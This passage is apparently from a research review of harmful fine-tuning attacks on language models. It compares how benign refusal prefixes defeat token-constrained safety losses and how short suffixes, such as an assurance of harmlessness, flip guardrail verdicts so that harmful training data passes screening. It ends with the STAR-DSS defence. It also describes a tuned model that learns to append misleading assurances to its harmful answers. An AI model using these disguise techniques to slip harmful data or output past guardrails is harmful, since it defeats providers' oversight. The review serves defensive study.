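Sample responses fit the explanation. When asked for help with a cyberattack, the models trained with the ordinary loss and the constrained loss both began with a refusal and then gave instructions. Peng and colleagues do not report how many of the test responses followed this pattern. If nearly all of them did, the chance of a harmful answer after an opening refusal was about 94% on HEx-PHI and 99% on AdvBench, well above the 65% in the invented example.

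This is only one small model, and the constrained loss had already failed on it without any prefix when the harmful examples were mixed with maths data. A very low score alone therefore doesn't show that the prefix caused the failure. The comparison in the table is better evidence, because the harmful answers are the same and only the prefix differs. Llama-2-7B-Chat would be a more demanding test, since the constrained loss had worked much better on it, but Peng and colleagues don't report that test. The defence would probably fail there too, because it protects the same five positions, but it is unclear whether the score would fall as far.

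### Whether tuned models can finish a refusal

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to complete a refusal it has begun, even when the training data contains no refusals. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) divided a model's response to a harmful request into three stages: recognising the harm, opening with a refusal and completing the refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for five epochs on ten openly harmful examples, and separately on ten examples that teach an obedient identity.

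To test the last stage, they took refusals from the untuned model, cut them off at various lengths and had the tuned models continue them. They used a guardrail model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the results as safe or unsafe. They then divided the number of unsafe responses by the number the same tuned model produced when it wrote its own opening. A value of 100% would mean the supplied refusal made no difference.

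Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the rate of unsafe answers was still around half of what it was without the refusal. The model with the obedient identity was worse at completing refusals than the one trained on harmful answers. A system prompt that encourages safe behaviour helped both models only slightly.

The models' internal states suggest that a failure to detect harm doesn't fully explain this. In the model with the obedient identity, the signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones was about as clear as in the original model. In the model trained on harmful answers, the signal was clear in the middle layers and faded only in the upper ones. Both kinds of tuning also made refusal openings much less likely, which is the only part of the damage that an early-token defence directly addresses.

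These results concern one model, but they fit the 78% rate of harm after a refusal that Kazdan and colleagues measured in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after openly harmful training. The constrained loss protected the same Llama-2 model well against undisguised data, but Leong and colleagues tuned with the ordinary loss, which may explain the apparent conflict. By limiting changes at the opening, the constrained loss may also have reduced the damage that spreads to responses after a refusal. With a benign prefix, the attack doesn't depend on that spread, because every example trains the model to give a harmful answer after a refusal.

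Refusals can fail to hold even without harmful fine-tuning. *ShallowDefend* made models commit to refusing, then supplied the first few tokens of a harmful reply. In models without the paper's added safety training, a handful of tokens removed most of the refusal's protection. The added training helped a Llama model considerably but Alibaba's Qwen3 only marginally. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that a short harmful passage can turn a response harmful after a long refusal. In both cases someone else has to insert the harmful text, whereas a model tuned on disguised examples has learned to produce it on its own.

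Kazdan and colleagues found that training data with no harmful content can also break the link between opening with a refusal and actually refusing, in open models and in two commercial ones. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of failure across 16 models, with safety scores falling by roughly 50 points on average. A provider therefore can't rely on an early-token defence plus a screen for harmful content to prevent this.

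### Whether a longer protected window would help

The provider could apply the strong constraint to more tokens. In the example above, a 30-token window would include the switch to harmful content at token 21 and should keep the harmful token's probability near 1%. But the customer chooses the length of the refusal and can make it longer than the window, so the constraint would have to cover the whole response to work against every prefix.

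Qi and colleagues set the same $b$ at every position on Llama-2-7B-Chat and measured the effect on ordinary tasks. The figures for summaries and queries measure word overlap with a reference answer, and those for GSM8K measure accuracy.

| Task | Before tuning | Ordinary loss | Published schedule | $b = 0.5$ throughout | $b = 2$ throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 25.5% | 51.7% | 50.1% | 49.8% | 42.5% |
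| Database queries | 14.9% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 92.6% |
| GSM8K maths | 25.5% | 41.7% | 37.4% | 34.8% | 2.1% |

With the strong constraint applied throughout, the model lost about a third of the improvement that ordinary training gave on summaries and less than a tenth of the improvement on queries. Few customers would pay for fine-tuning with those losses, or with the collapse in maths.

The moderate setting, $b = 0.5$, impairs ordinary fine-tuning only a little more than the published schedule does, and it resists change to some degree at every token position. At token 21 in the example, the gradient would fall to 9% by the time the token's probability reached 0.5. This would slow harmful learning without stopping it, so the outcome would probably depend on the number of updates in the customer's job. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report testing a uniform constraint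 on data with a benign prefix. Such a test would be useful and take little compute.

Even the five-token window can greatly reduce task accuracy, though results vary a lot. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports tests with 10% harmful data mixed into GSM8K. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 55.95% accuracy with the constrained loss and 81.65% with ordinary training. The untuned model had 56.56%, so with the constrained loss it learned essentially no maths. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the constrained loss did slightly better than ordinary training. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it lowered accuracy by under 3 points, whereas Peng and colleagues found a drop of more than 20 points on the same model and task. The two papers used different training settings and different harmful data, and it's hard to say which difference matters.

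The share of the answer inside the window doesn't seem to determine how much the constraint reduces performance. The same paper tuned the Qwen model to sort news articles by topic, a task whose answers are short labels that probably fit almost entirely within five tokens. Accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 89.9% for ordinary training. The untuned model already had 83.2%, so it presumably gave the right labels a high probability and needed little of the change that the constraint limits. A longer window should reduce performance most for customers whose answers differ most from what the model would have written, and these customers often have the best reason to fine-tune.

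A longer window can also provide only limited safety. The constraint keeps the tuned model's predictions close to the reference model's, but those predictions depend on the preceding text. Once a training response has turned harmful, the reference model also assigns fairly high probability to further harmful text. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* tested a KL penalty on every token of every response, again with 10% harmful data, this time mixed into the news task. The attack success rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, was 73%, compared with 95% after ordinary training. The paper attributes part of the weakness to this effect of harmful text on the reference model. A stronger penalty might have lowered the rate further, but with more harm to task performance. Against a benign prefix, a long window would probably help most at the point where the response turns harmful, because the reference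 model still assigns high probability to a safe continuation there.

Providers that let the reference model write the opening could also extend it from 15 tokens to 50, but the tuned model would still take over afterwards. In tests by Leong and colleagues, 50 tokens of genuine refusal prevented only about half of the unsafe answers. If the reference model wrote the whole response, the customer would get no benefit from fine-tuning.

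## How a misleading suffix changes a guardrail's verdict

A provider can screen out harmful examples before training with a guardrail model, which reads the whole response, including any harmful answer that follows an opening refusal. The provider therefore doesn't have to guess which tokens need protection. But the guardrail gives a single verdict on the whole response, and a sentence or two at the end can change that verdict.

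### From a training example to a verdict

A guardrail model answers a fixed question about a piece of text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first such model, which receives a list of forbidden kinds of content, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the response. The model must begin its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates. IBM's guardrail, described in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), works in much the same way but answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a particular risk is present. In both cases the final instruction comes after the customer's text.

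The guardrail produces this answer by ordinary next-token prediction, and only the raw scores of the two possible answers matter here. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng and colleagues turn them into a probability that the text is safe:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{unsafe}}),$$

where $z_{\text{safe}}$ and $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the raw scores of the two answers and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For Granite Guardian, "No" takes the place of "safe" and "Yes" the place of "unsafe".

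If the provider accepts the more likely answer, an example passes whenever its safety probability $s$ is above 0.5. To reverse an "unsafe" verdict, added text has to raise the difference between the two scores by more than $\log\frac{1-s}{s}$. This threshold is about 0.4 when $s$ is 0.4, 2.2 when $s$ is 0.1 and 4.6 when $s$ is 0.01. A suffix that raised the difference by the same amount for every example would therefore get borderline examples through but leave the most clearly unsafe ones blocked.

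Under rejection sampling, the harmful tokens in an example that passes the guardrail count at full weight in the training loss. The suffix can't affect the loss on the harmful answer because it comes after the answer. For the same model weights, the harmful tokens therefore produce the same gradient as they would in an undisguised example, whereas a benign prefix would change that gradient.

### Five guardrails and two suffixes

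Peng and colleagues wrote two suffixes, an assurance that the response is harmless and a short refusal. They added each suffix to every harmful response in PureBad and ran five guardrail models on the results. The table gives the false-negative rates.

| Guardrail model | No suffix | Assurance of harmlessness | Short refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15% | 13% | 37% |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 19% | 22% |
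| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 34% | 16% |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | 22% | 13% |
| Granite Guardian-3.2-5B | 3% | 14% | 12% |

The assurance made Granite Guardian-3.1-2B miss about eleven times as many examples, but it hardly affected Llama Guard. The short refusal was the most effective suffix against Llama Guard-3-1B.

Even in the worst case, the guardrail caught 63% of the examples, so Peng and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the suffixes reliably fool the two families. They also conclude that a suffix tends to work across one family of guardrails and that its effect tends to vary between families. The results for the assurance fit this conclusion well. Those for the short refusal fit it less well, because it raised the false-negative rate of all five models, and by more points for the three Granite models than for Llama Guard-3-8B. The rate for Llama Guard-3-8B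 rose by only four points, or four examples if PureBad has 100, which is too few to conclude much from.

The guardrail that performed best on undisguised data was also affected most by the assurance. A provider that compared these models only by their false-negative rates on ordinary harmful data could not have predicted this. All three Granite models missed 3% of harmful examples without a suffix, but between 14% and 34% with the assurance.

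### Training on the examples that pass

Peng and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on whatever the guardrail let through. The table gives safety scores for the tuned models.

| Screening | Suffix | Harmful examples kept | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | None | 3% | 56.36 | 79.23 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | Assurance | 34% | 3.63 | 14.81 |
| No screening | Assurance | 100% | 3.63 | 1.35 |
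| Llama Guard-3-8B | None | 18% | 40.61 | 56.35 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | Short refusal | 22% | 19.09 | 26.92 |

With the assurance in place, screening with the Granite model barely helped. It removed two thirds of the harmful examples, but the remaining third was more than enough to undo the model's safety training. The HEx-PHI score was the same as with no screening, and the AdvBench score was only about 13 points higher. The tuned model scored 47.13% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 47.26% when the guardrail had screened undisguised data, so a loss of general ability would not have alerted anyone to the attack.

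The Llama Guard results are harder to explain. With the short refusal added, Llama Guard passed only four more examples in every hundred, yet the AdvBench score fell by more than half. The examples that passed may have been more damaging, or the suffix may have affected training in some other way. The drop could also be chance, since Peng and colleagues report a single figure for each condition and results from small training sets can vary quite a lot. The number of examples that pass is therefore only a rough guide to the damage.

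Microsoft's stricter policy would almost certainly have stopped the same upload, because the guardrail still flagged 66% of it. A suffix would have to work on every example in the file to get past such a policy. That is much harder unless the customer can find out in advance which examples will pass.

The fine-tuned model can also learn to produce the suffix itself. In a sample response from Peng and colleagues, the model trained without screening gave harmful instructions and then added the assurance by itself. A guardrail that monitors the deployed model's output might then encounter the same misleading text.

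### What could give the ending its influence

Peng and colleagues also had Granite Guardian-3.1-2B score the responses at successive points, a technique their defence builds on. On undisguised PureBad responses, the average safety probability stayed near zero throughout. With the assurance added, it stayed low during the harmful answer and rose sharply only near the end. The guardrail had therefore rated most of these responses unsafe until the last few words changed its verdict. When the researchers put a refusal at the start instead, the average began high and dropped as the response turned harmful.

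This shows that the suffix causes the change, but there are several possible explanations. The ending may matter because it is the last thing the guardrail processes before the question. The guardrail may have learned that certain phrases, such as refusals, go with safe responses. Or it may treat the assurance as a true statement about the text, or even as an instruction. Peng and colleagues don't test these explanations against each other, for example by putting the assurance at the start of the response or adding a neutral sentence of the same length at the end.

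The best support for a learned association, at least for refusals, comes from a later paper, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026). It examines two public datasets used to train guardrails. One contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". A guardrail trained on such data has almost no examples of refusals that are also harmful, so it can do well in training by treating any refusal as safe.

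The researchers then inserted refusal sentences into harmful responses and tested nine guardrails. WildGuard-7B, which was trained on the first dataset, changed a correct "harmful" verdict on 37.72% of the harmful responses when a refusal came at the start. Three neutral or unrelated sentences in the same place changed only 0.71%. More complete refusals changed more verdicts. A fragment that refused nothing changed none, a bare statement of inability changed 4.63%, and the full sentence changed 21.35%. Two guardrails trained on a wider range of safe responses changed far fewer verdicts, about 5%, which was close to their rates for the neutral sentences. These guardrails differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training data is responsible.

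Feng and colleagues also moved the refusal to the middle and the end of the response. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses in Aegis2, one of their test sets, for which at least one of three refusal sentences reversed a correct verdict.

| Guardrail model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 54.82 | 56.35 | 59.39 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 30.10 | 27.30 | 23.72 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 11.93 | 10.41 | 12.69 |
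| Llama Guard-3-1B | 8.12 | 14.72 | 39.09 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 12.18 | 11.68 | 23.86 |
| Average of seven models | 20.35 | 19.73 | 25.34 |

Refusals do not always have the most effect at the end of a response. On the WildGuardTest test set, the average was highest for refusals at the start, at 16.39% compared with 12.17% for the end. Llama Guard 3 is a partial exception, since both sizes were most susceptible at the end on all three of the researchers' test sets. This agrees with what Peng and colleagues found for the 1B model. Llama Guard-3-1B caught only 48.73% of the harmful responses in Aegis2 to begin with, so the figure of 39.09% means that a closing refusal reversed about four fifths of its correct verdicts. Meta has not published details of this model's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it has the same imbalance. The researchers tested neutral sentences only at the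 start, so it is unclear how much of the effect at the end comes from the refusal itself.

Feng and colleagues also searched inside the guardrails for the components that carried the effect of an opening refusal, and switched them off. These made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered, depending on the model. Switching them off also reduced the effect of refusals at the end, although the search had used only refusals at the start. On Aegis2, the average for the end position fell from 25.34% to 6.31%. The same components therefore seem partly responsible at both positions, which makes a learned response to refusals a more likely explanation than something peculiar to the last words.

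The guardrails could still recognise real refusals afterwards, and their accuracy on unmodified text changed little on average. But part of the improvement in some of them probably came from labelling text harmful more often in general. The share of Llama Guard-3-1B's "harmful" verdicts on WildGuardTest that were correct, calculated from the published scores, fell from about 70% to 56%. A provider using it would then reject more harmless data.

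Mistaking the whole response for a refusal explains only some of these changed verdicts. Feng and colleagues checked this using the five of the nine guardrails that also report whether a response refuses. When an opening refusal reversed a guardrail's verdict on harm, the guardrail also changed its answer about refusal in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. Often, it still classed the response as complying with the request but no longer classed it as harmful.

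All of this concerns refusals, but the text that worked so well against Granite Guardian was an assurance. There is little evidence on whether such statements change guardrails' verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested responses with added text asking for a "safe" verdict and found almost no effect on four specialised safety classifiers. The largest change was in Llama Guard 3 8B, whose false-negative rate rose from 4% to 6%, or one more example out of 50. The added text had a much larger effect on a general-purpose judge model of similar size. The test did not include Granite Guardian, which may be unusually easy to influence with claims about the text it is assessing, but this is a guess.

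### Differences between classifiers

Studies of other kinds of added text also find that each classifier has its own weaknesses. Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless passage after each harmful response. WildGuard had been the most accurate of their four classifiers, missing only 2% of harmful responses, but it missed all of them once the passage was added. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose only from 4% to 8%. ShieldGemma, a Google model, improved, missing 28% instead of half. The miss rate of the fourth classifier, which comes from the HarmBench project, depended heavily on length and rose from 12% to 94% with the longest passages. The test set had only 50 harmful responses, but WildGuard's change from 2% to 100% is far too large to be chance. The two suffixes that Peng and colleagues used are only a sentence or two long, so length can't explain their results.

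An ending's effect depends on its content as well as its position. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed pieces of text to 300 harmful replies and ran eight automatic judges on them, including two guardrail models and a simple keyword filter. When the added text was a closing warning that the information was dangerous, no judge changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe", and Llama Guard 4 caught 16 replies that it had previously missed. This makes sense if the judge treats the warning as further evidence of harm.

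*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports a similar result from a study that asked eleven general-purpose language models which of two answers was safer. In one test the answers were identical except for an added phrase, so the correct response was a tie. Nine of the models preferred the copy that began with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo by a margin of 97 percentage points. A friendly offer of further help at the end moved eight models by five points or less, even though such offers often follow refusals in safety data. When the two answers came from different models, which is closer to normal use, the largest shift from an apology was 15 points. Preferences between answers don't translate directly into false-negative rates, but these results suggest that a phrase can be common in safe responses and still have little influence on a judge.

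Newer guardrails vary just as much. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, text that claimed a legitimate purpose reversed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts on harmful replies. Running the guardrail again didn't help, because nearly all of those errors appeared on all three repeats. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, less than the 1.5% that changed when it was rerun on the same text. Two people checked a sample of the changed verdicts across judges and found that 90 out of 100 were genuine errors.

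A judge's instructions can matter more than its underlying model. GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9% of its correct verdicts when a refusal came before the harmful reply, even though its instructions already warned that such a reply was still unsafe. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same model a shorter prompt that told it to ignore tone and framing and assess only whether usable harmful content was present, the rate fell to 1.7%. This is an easy change for a provider that uses a general model as its screen, though it isn't clear that it would work equally well against text added after the harmful reply. The study is also limited in ways that matter for fine-tuning, since the replies came from older models and about 60% of them broke off mid-sentence.

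A stronger general model may resist added text better than the small guardrails do. In *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks Under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings*, Li, Wang and Li (2025) found that added text alone raised the share of harmful examples that passed Claude Sonnet 4 from 1.5% to only 11.2%. At that rate, though, about ten of 90 uploaded harmful examples would still pass, as many as Qi and colleagues needed for their 2023 attack.

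## How much safety is lost, and how far the measurements reach

Added text could make harmful data more dangerous by getting more of it past a defence, or by increasing the damage each example does during training. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* includes training runs with no defence, which help separate the two effects.

### Disguised data without a defence

Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the ordinary loss on three versions of PureBad: the original, one with a benign prefix on every response, and one with an assurance of harmlessness at the end of every response. The table shows safety scores on HEx-PHI and AdvBench, and accuracy on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

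| Training data | HEx-PHI | AdvBench | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 75.45 | 90.19 | 47.54 | 59.14 |
| PureBad | 4.85 | 3.27 | 47.18 | 58.71 |
| PureBad with a benign prefix | 4.55 | 3.65 | 47.14 | 59.14 |
| PureBad with the assurance | 3.63 | 1.35 | 46.91 | 58.63 |

The untuned model gave 469 safe responses to the 520 AdvBench prompts. It gave 17 after training on plain PureBad, 19 with the prefix added and 7 with the assurance added. A difference of ten responses between single runs is too small to show that the assurance made the data more harmful. The disguise matters because it allows damage that a defence would otherwise have prevented, as the prefix did with the constrained loss.

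These runs can't rule out a smaller effect of the added text itself. The model saw every harmful example ten times, which left almost no safety to lose, so even a suffix that doubled the damage per example would hardly have changed the scores. A better test, which Peng and colleagues don't report, would use few enough harmful examples that the model stays partly safe when they aren't disguised.

### How much damage a small leak does

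An upload with a small share of harmful data can do almost as much damage as one that is entirely harmful. When Peng and colleagues corrupted 5% of a GSM8K maths dataset with PureBad examples, the AdvBench safety score fell to 4.23. Screening the data with Granite Guardian-3.1-2B raised the score only to 55.19, recovering about three fifths of the lost safety.

That recovery is surprisingly poor, given that the same guardrail brought the score to 79.23 when the whole upload was harmful. If it again missed 3% of the harmful examples, only about one in 600 of the remaining examples was harmful. The maths training itself probably caused some of the damage. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, and safety fell substantially in all four cases. Peng and colleagues don't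 report an undefended run on clean maths data, so it is unclear how much of the loss any screen could have prevented.

The paper also doesn't give the size of the mixed dataset. GSM8K has about 7,500 training examples, so 5% of that would be several times the 100 examples that PureBad probably contains. The researchers presumably either repeated harmful examples or used only part of the maths data. This matters because other experiments suggest that the number of harmful examples often predicts the damage better than their share.

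Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, varied both. They gave a Llama 3 8B base model safety training, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K questions mixed with harmful examples from the public BeaverTails dataset. The table gives attack success rates on 1,000 other BeaverTails prompts.

| Training examples | Harmful share | Harmful examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
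| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 38.7% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 55.7% |
| 2,500 | 10% | 250 | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 57.3% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 71.3% |

With the harmful share held at 10%, the attack success rate almost quadrupled as the dataset grew. The 200 harmful examples in a set of 2,000 did about as much damage as 300 in a set of 1,000, perhaps because the larger set meant more updates to the weights. Earlier safety training also made a large difference. The same upload of 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, gave a rate of 48.1% after safety training on 1,000 alignment examples and 16.2% after training on 10,000. A provider therefore can't use a curve measured on one model to predict the damage to another.

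The damage can also level off quickly as the share of harmful examples grows. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples to sort news articles. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 8% when none of the examples were harmful, 93% when 5% (250 examples) were, and 95% when 10% were.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a hidden trigger was present, and repeated each setting five times. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained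 through OpenAI's service. In related pretraining experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples to succeed when each batch contained many of them. The researchers suggest that a model must be updated on such data a certain number of times, which would fit the results from Ham and colleagues.

If this holds for response adaptation, a guardrail's false-negative rate is a poor measure of risk unless the size of the upload is also known. At a rate of 3%, the guardrail misses three of 100 harmful examples, or 300 of 10,000.

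More poisoned data doesn't always have a stronger effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on examples of a model gaming the criteria for its task, under a system prompt that asked for this. The tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about as often as the untuned model. When these examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. The contrast seems to teach the model to connect the behaviour with the unusual prompt. This requires something in the prompts that marks the poisoned examples, and response adaptation leaves prompts unchanged, so the effect probably matters little for the results here. It is still a good reason to test suspicious data mixed with ordinary data as well as by itself.

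### An unexplained fall with Llama Guard

In Peng and colleagues' screening tests, the short refusal raised Llama Guard-3-8B's false-negative rate only from 18% to 22%, but the tuned model's AdvBench score fell from 56.35 to 26.92, or from 293 safe responses to 140. If PureBad has 100 examples, that means four more leaked through, and each lowered the score by over seven points on average. The score fell by about 1.5 points per example between 3 and 18 leaked examples, and by about one point per example between 22 and 34. These comparisons are rough because they combine results from two guardrails and two suffixes, but the drop between 18 and 22 still stands out.

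One plausible cause is that different examples got through. The assurance lowered the false-negative rate of Llama Guard-3-1B from 15% to 13%, so added text can also make a guardrail catch examples it would otherwise have missed. A net change of four could therefore result from many more examples switching between caught and missed. The 18 that passed without a suffix may have been fairly mild, or of a kind that Llama Guard's policy doesn't cover. Peng and colleagues suggest that differences in policy may explain why some guardrails miss more of this data than others. Examples that pass only because of the suffix could be much more plainly harmful.

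The larger set also gave the model more training. If the training used a single device (the paper doesn't say), batches of four give five updates per epoch for 18 examples and six for 22, or 50 and 60 updates over the ten epochs. Ten updates can matter a lot if the model is close to losing its refusals. In tests by Qi and colleagues on Llama-2, most of the loss happened between the second and fourth updates, although those batches were much larger.

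Chance could explain some of the fall. In the most extreme case Fraser and colleagues found, a Llama-3.2-1B model tuned on harmless data complied with either 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. The fall with Llama Guard is about three times that difference, but training on some 20 examples may well be less stable than training on the 14,624 in their experiment. The HEx-PHI score also fell by about half, but this is weak confirmation because both benchmarks tested the same two models, so one unlucky training run would have lowered both scores.

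The closing refusal may also have made each example more damaging. The undefended results don't rule this out, because they cover only the assurance and safety was left too low for such an effect to show. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall in safety to the mixture of harmful and harmless text, but this doesn't explain its size. Their paper leaves the cause unsettled, though training on the same 22 examples with and without the refusal, with several seeds each, would help considerably to identify it. My best guess from the published figures is that the fall came from a change in which examples leaked, made worse by an unlucky run.

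### Why capability tests miss the damage

Fine-tuning on the three wholly harmful datasets lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 0.63 points and ARC-Challenge accuracy by at most 0.51. A provider that ran only these tests would have had no reason to suspect that the model now answered nearly every harmful request.

Honest customers can reduce a model's general knowledge more than attackers do. Ordinary training on the maths data with 5% harmful examples lowered the MMLU score to 45.44%, below the score for any of the wholly harmful datasets. An alarm based on lost general knowledge would therefore flag a maths customer before an attacker whose file was entirely harmful.

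Accuracy on the customer's own task is also a poor warning of lost safety. In the news-sorting test from *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, accuracy was 90.9% with no harmful data and 91.2% with 5% harmful data, although refusals fell sharply. Ham and colleagues saw maths accuracy fall from 41.1% to 37.1% when half the data was harmful, but that model was also trained on only half as many maths examples.

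A test of truthfulness might do better. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 90,000 general examples and 22,000 harmful ones. MMLU fell by less than two points and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, hardly changed. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 47.12 to 15.91. They attribute the drop to misinformation in the harmful data. A small upload without much misinformation might not have the same effect, and Peng and colleagues did not run TruthfulQA.

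### Limits of the direct tests

Peng and colleagues ran all their training experiments on response adaptation on one model with a billion parameters. Undisguised harmful data did similar damage to models of up to eight billion parameters, so the results without defences would probably carry over to those models. It is less clear how well the disguise would work against defences on larger models, particularly where a defence does better to begin with.

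The experiments also cover only one prefix and two suffixes, with the same wording in every harmful response, so they can't show how much the results depend on that wording. The attack could be less effective in practice than these results suggest, since a provider might notice the same sentence in every response in a file.

The paper reports no seeds, repeat runs or error bars. This hardly matters for the fall from 90.19 to 3.27, which is far larger than any plausible variation between runs. It matters more when the data carried the assurance, where the results were 14.81 with Granite Guardian screening and 1.35 without it. With one run of each, we can't say with confidence how much the screening helped.

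GPT-4o judged all the responses, and Fraser and colleagues point out that different judges can disagree about the same text. The tuned model can also repeat the assurance, so GPT-4o may have had to assess text much like the text that misled Granite Guardian. If the assurance led GPT-4o to count harmful responses as safe, the safety score would have been too high. But the AdvBench score was only 1.35, so this can have happened with at most 7 of the 520 responses. Unless the model rarely repeated the assurance, the assurance almost never misled GPT-4o.

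Peng and colleagues report no undefended run with the short refusal, so there is no such reassurance for it. If the tuned model repeated the refusal and the judge wrongly counted those responses as safe, the model's true AdvBench score was below 26.92. The fall with Llama Guard would then be even larger, so this kind of error can't explain it. The risk is greater in tests of successful defences, where most responses are judged safe and more of those verdicts could be wrong.

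The choice of judge would matter a lot if these experiments were repeated. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* uses Llama Guard-3-8B to judge responses, which may be adequate for undisguised data. It would be a poor choice here, since Feng and colleagues found that ending a response with a refusal could reverse its verdict on nearly a quarter of the harmful responses in one test set. Researchers could check for this by judging each response with and without the repeated suffix.

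## Weighting each part of a response by its estimated safety

A fixed window of protected tokens gives little protection when the harm starts later, and the last sentence of a response can change a guardrail's verdict on the whole. Peng and colleagues designed a defence that avoids both problems. A guardrail model scores the response repeatedly as it unfolds, and training treats each part according to the score at that point. They call the score STAR (Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response) and the training method STAR-DSS (DSS stands for dynamic safety shaping).

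### The STAR score

The provider divides each training response into chunks of $M$ tokens, five in the published settings. It gives the guardrail the prompt and the first chunk, then the prompt and the first two chunks, and so on to the end. Each time, the provider turns the guardrail's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability, just as for a complete response. The STAR score of chunk $k$ is

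$$s_k = \sigma\big(z_{\text{safe}}(x, y_{1:kM}) - z_{\text{unsafe}}(x, y_{1:kM})\big),$$

where $y_{1:kM}$ is the response up to the end of that chunk. The last chunk's score is the one that ordinary screening uses for its single verdict. The guardrail needs no extra training, and the provider can compute all the scores before fine-tuning starts.

Peng and colleagues interpret the score as an estimate of how likely the response is to stay safe if it continues, but the guardrail is asked only about the text so far. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) define the forward-looking quantity directly, as the average harmfulness of a partial response's likely continuations. To estimate it, they had four language models write four continuations each and averaged a judge's ratings. They then trained a guardrail to predict that average. Of 813 unsafe responses, it flagged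 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, compared with 89.9% for a guardrail trained to detect harm already present.

Such a forecast could help just after a benign prefix, where the response has started to comply but contains nothing explicitly harmful yet. It wouldn't give early warning during the prefix itself, because most continuations of a refusal are safe.

### The training loss

STAR-DSS uses the score to balance two terms. One is the ordinary loss on the customer's token, and the other is the KL divergence from the reference model at that position:

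$$L = \sum_{k} \; \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{chunk } k} \Big[ s_k \big(-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big) + \lambda\,(1 - s_k)\, \mathrm{KL}_t \Big].$$

The provider chooses the penalty scale $\lambda$, which is 0.5 in the published settings. Training amounts to ordinary fine-tuning if every score is close to 1, while scores close to 0 make the loss mostly keep the model's predictions close to the reference model's.

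Suppose a response consists of three chunks, an opening refusal, a harmful passage and a closing assurance, and the guardrail scores them 0.95, 0.05 and 0.90.

| Chunk | STAR score | Weight on learning | Weight on the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Harmful passage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |
| Assurance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |

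Rejection sampling would use only the final score of 0.90, so it would accept the example and train on the harmful passage at full weight. STAR-DSS trains on that passage at 5% of full weight, with a penalty weight more than nine times as large.

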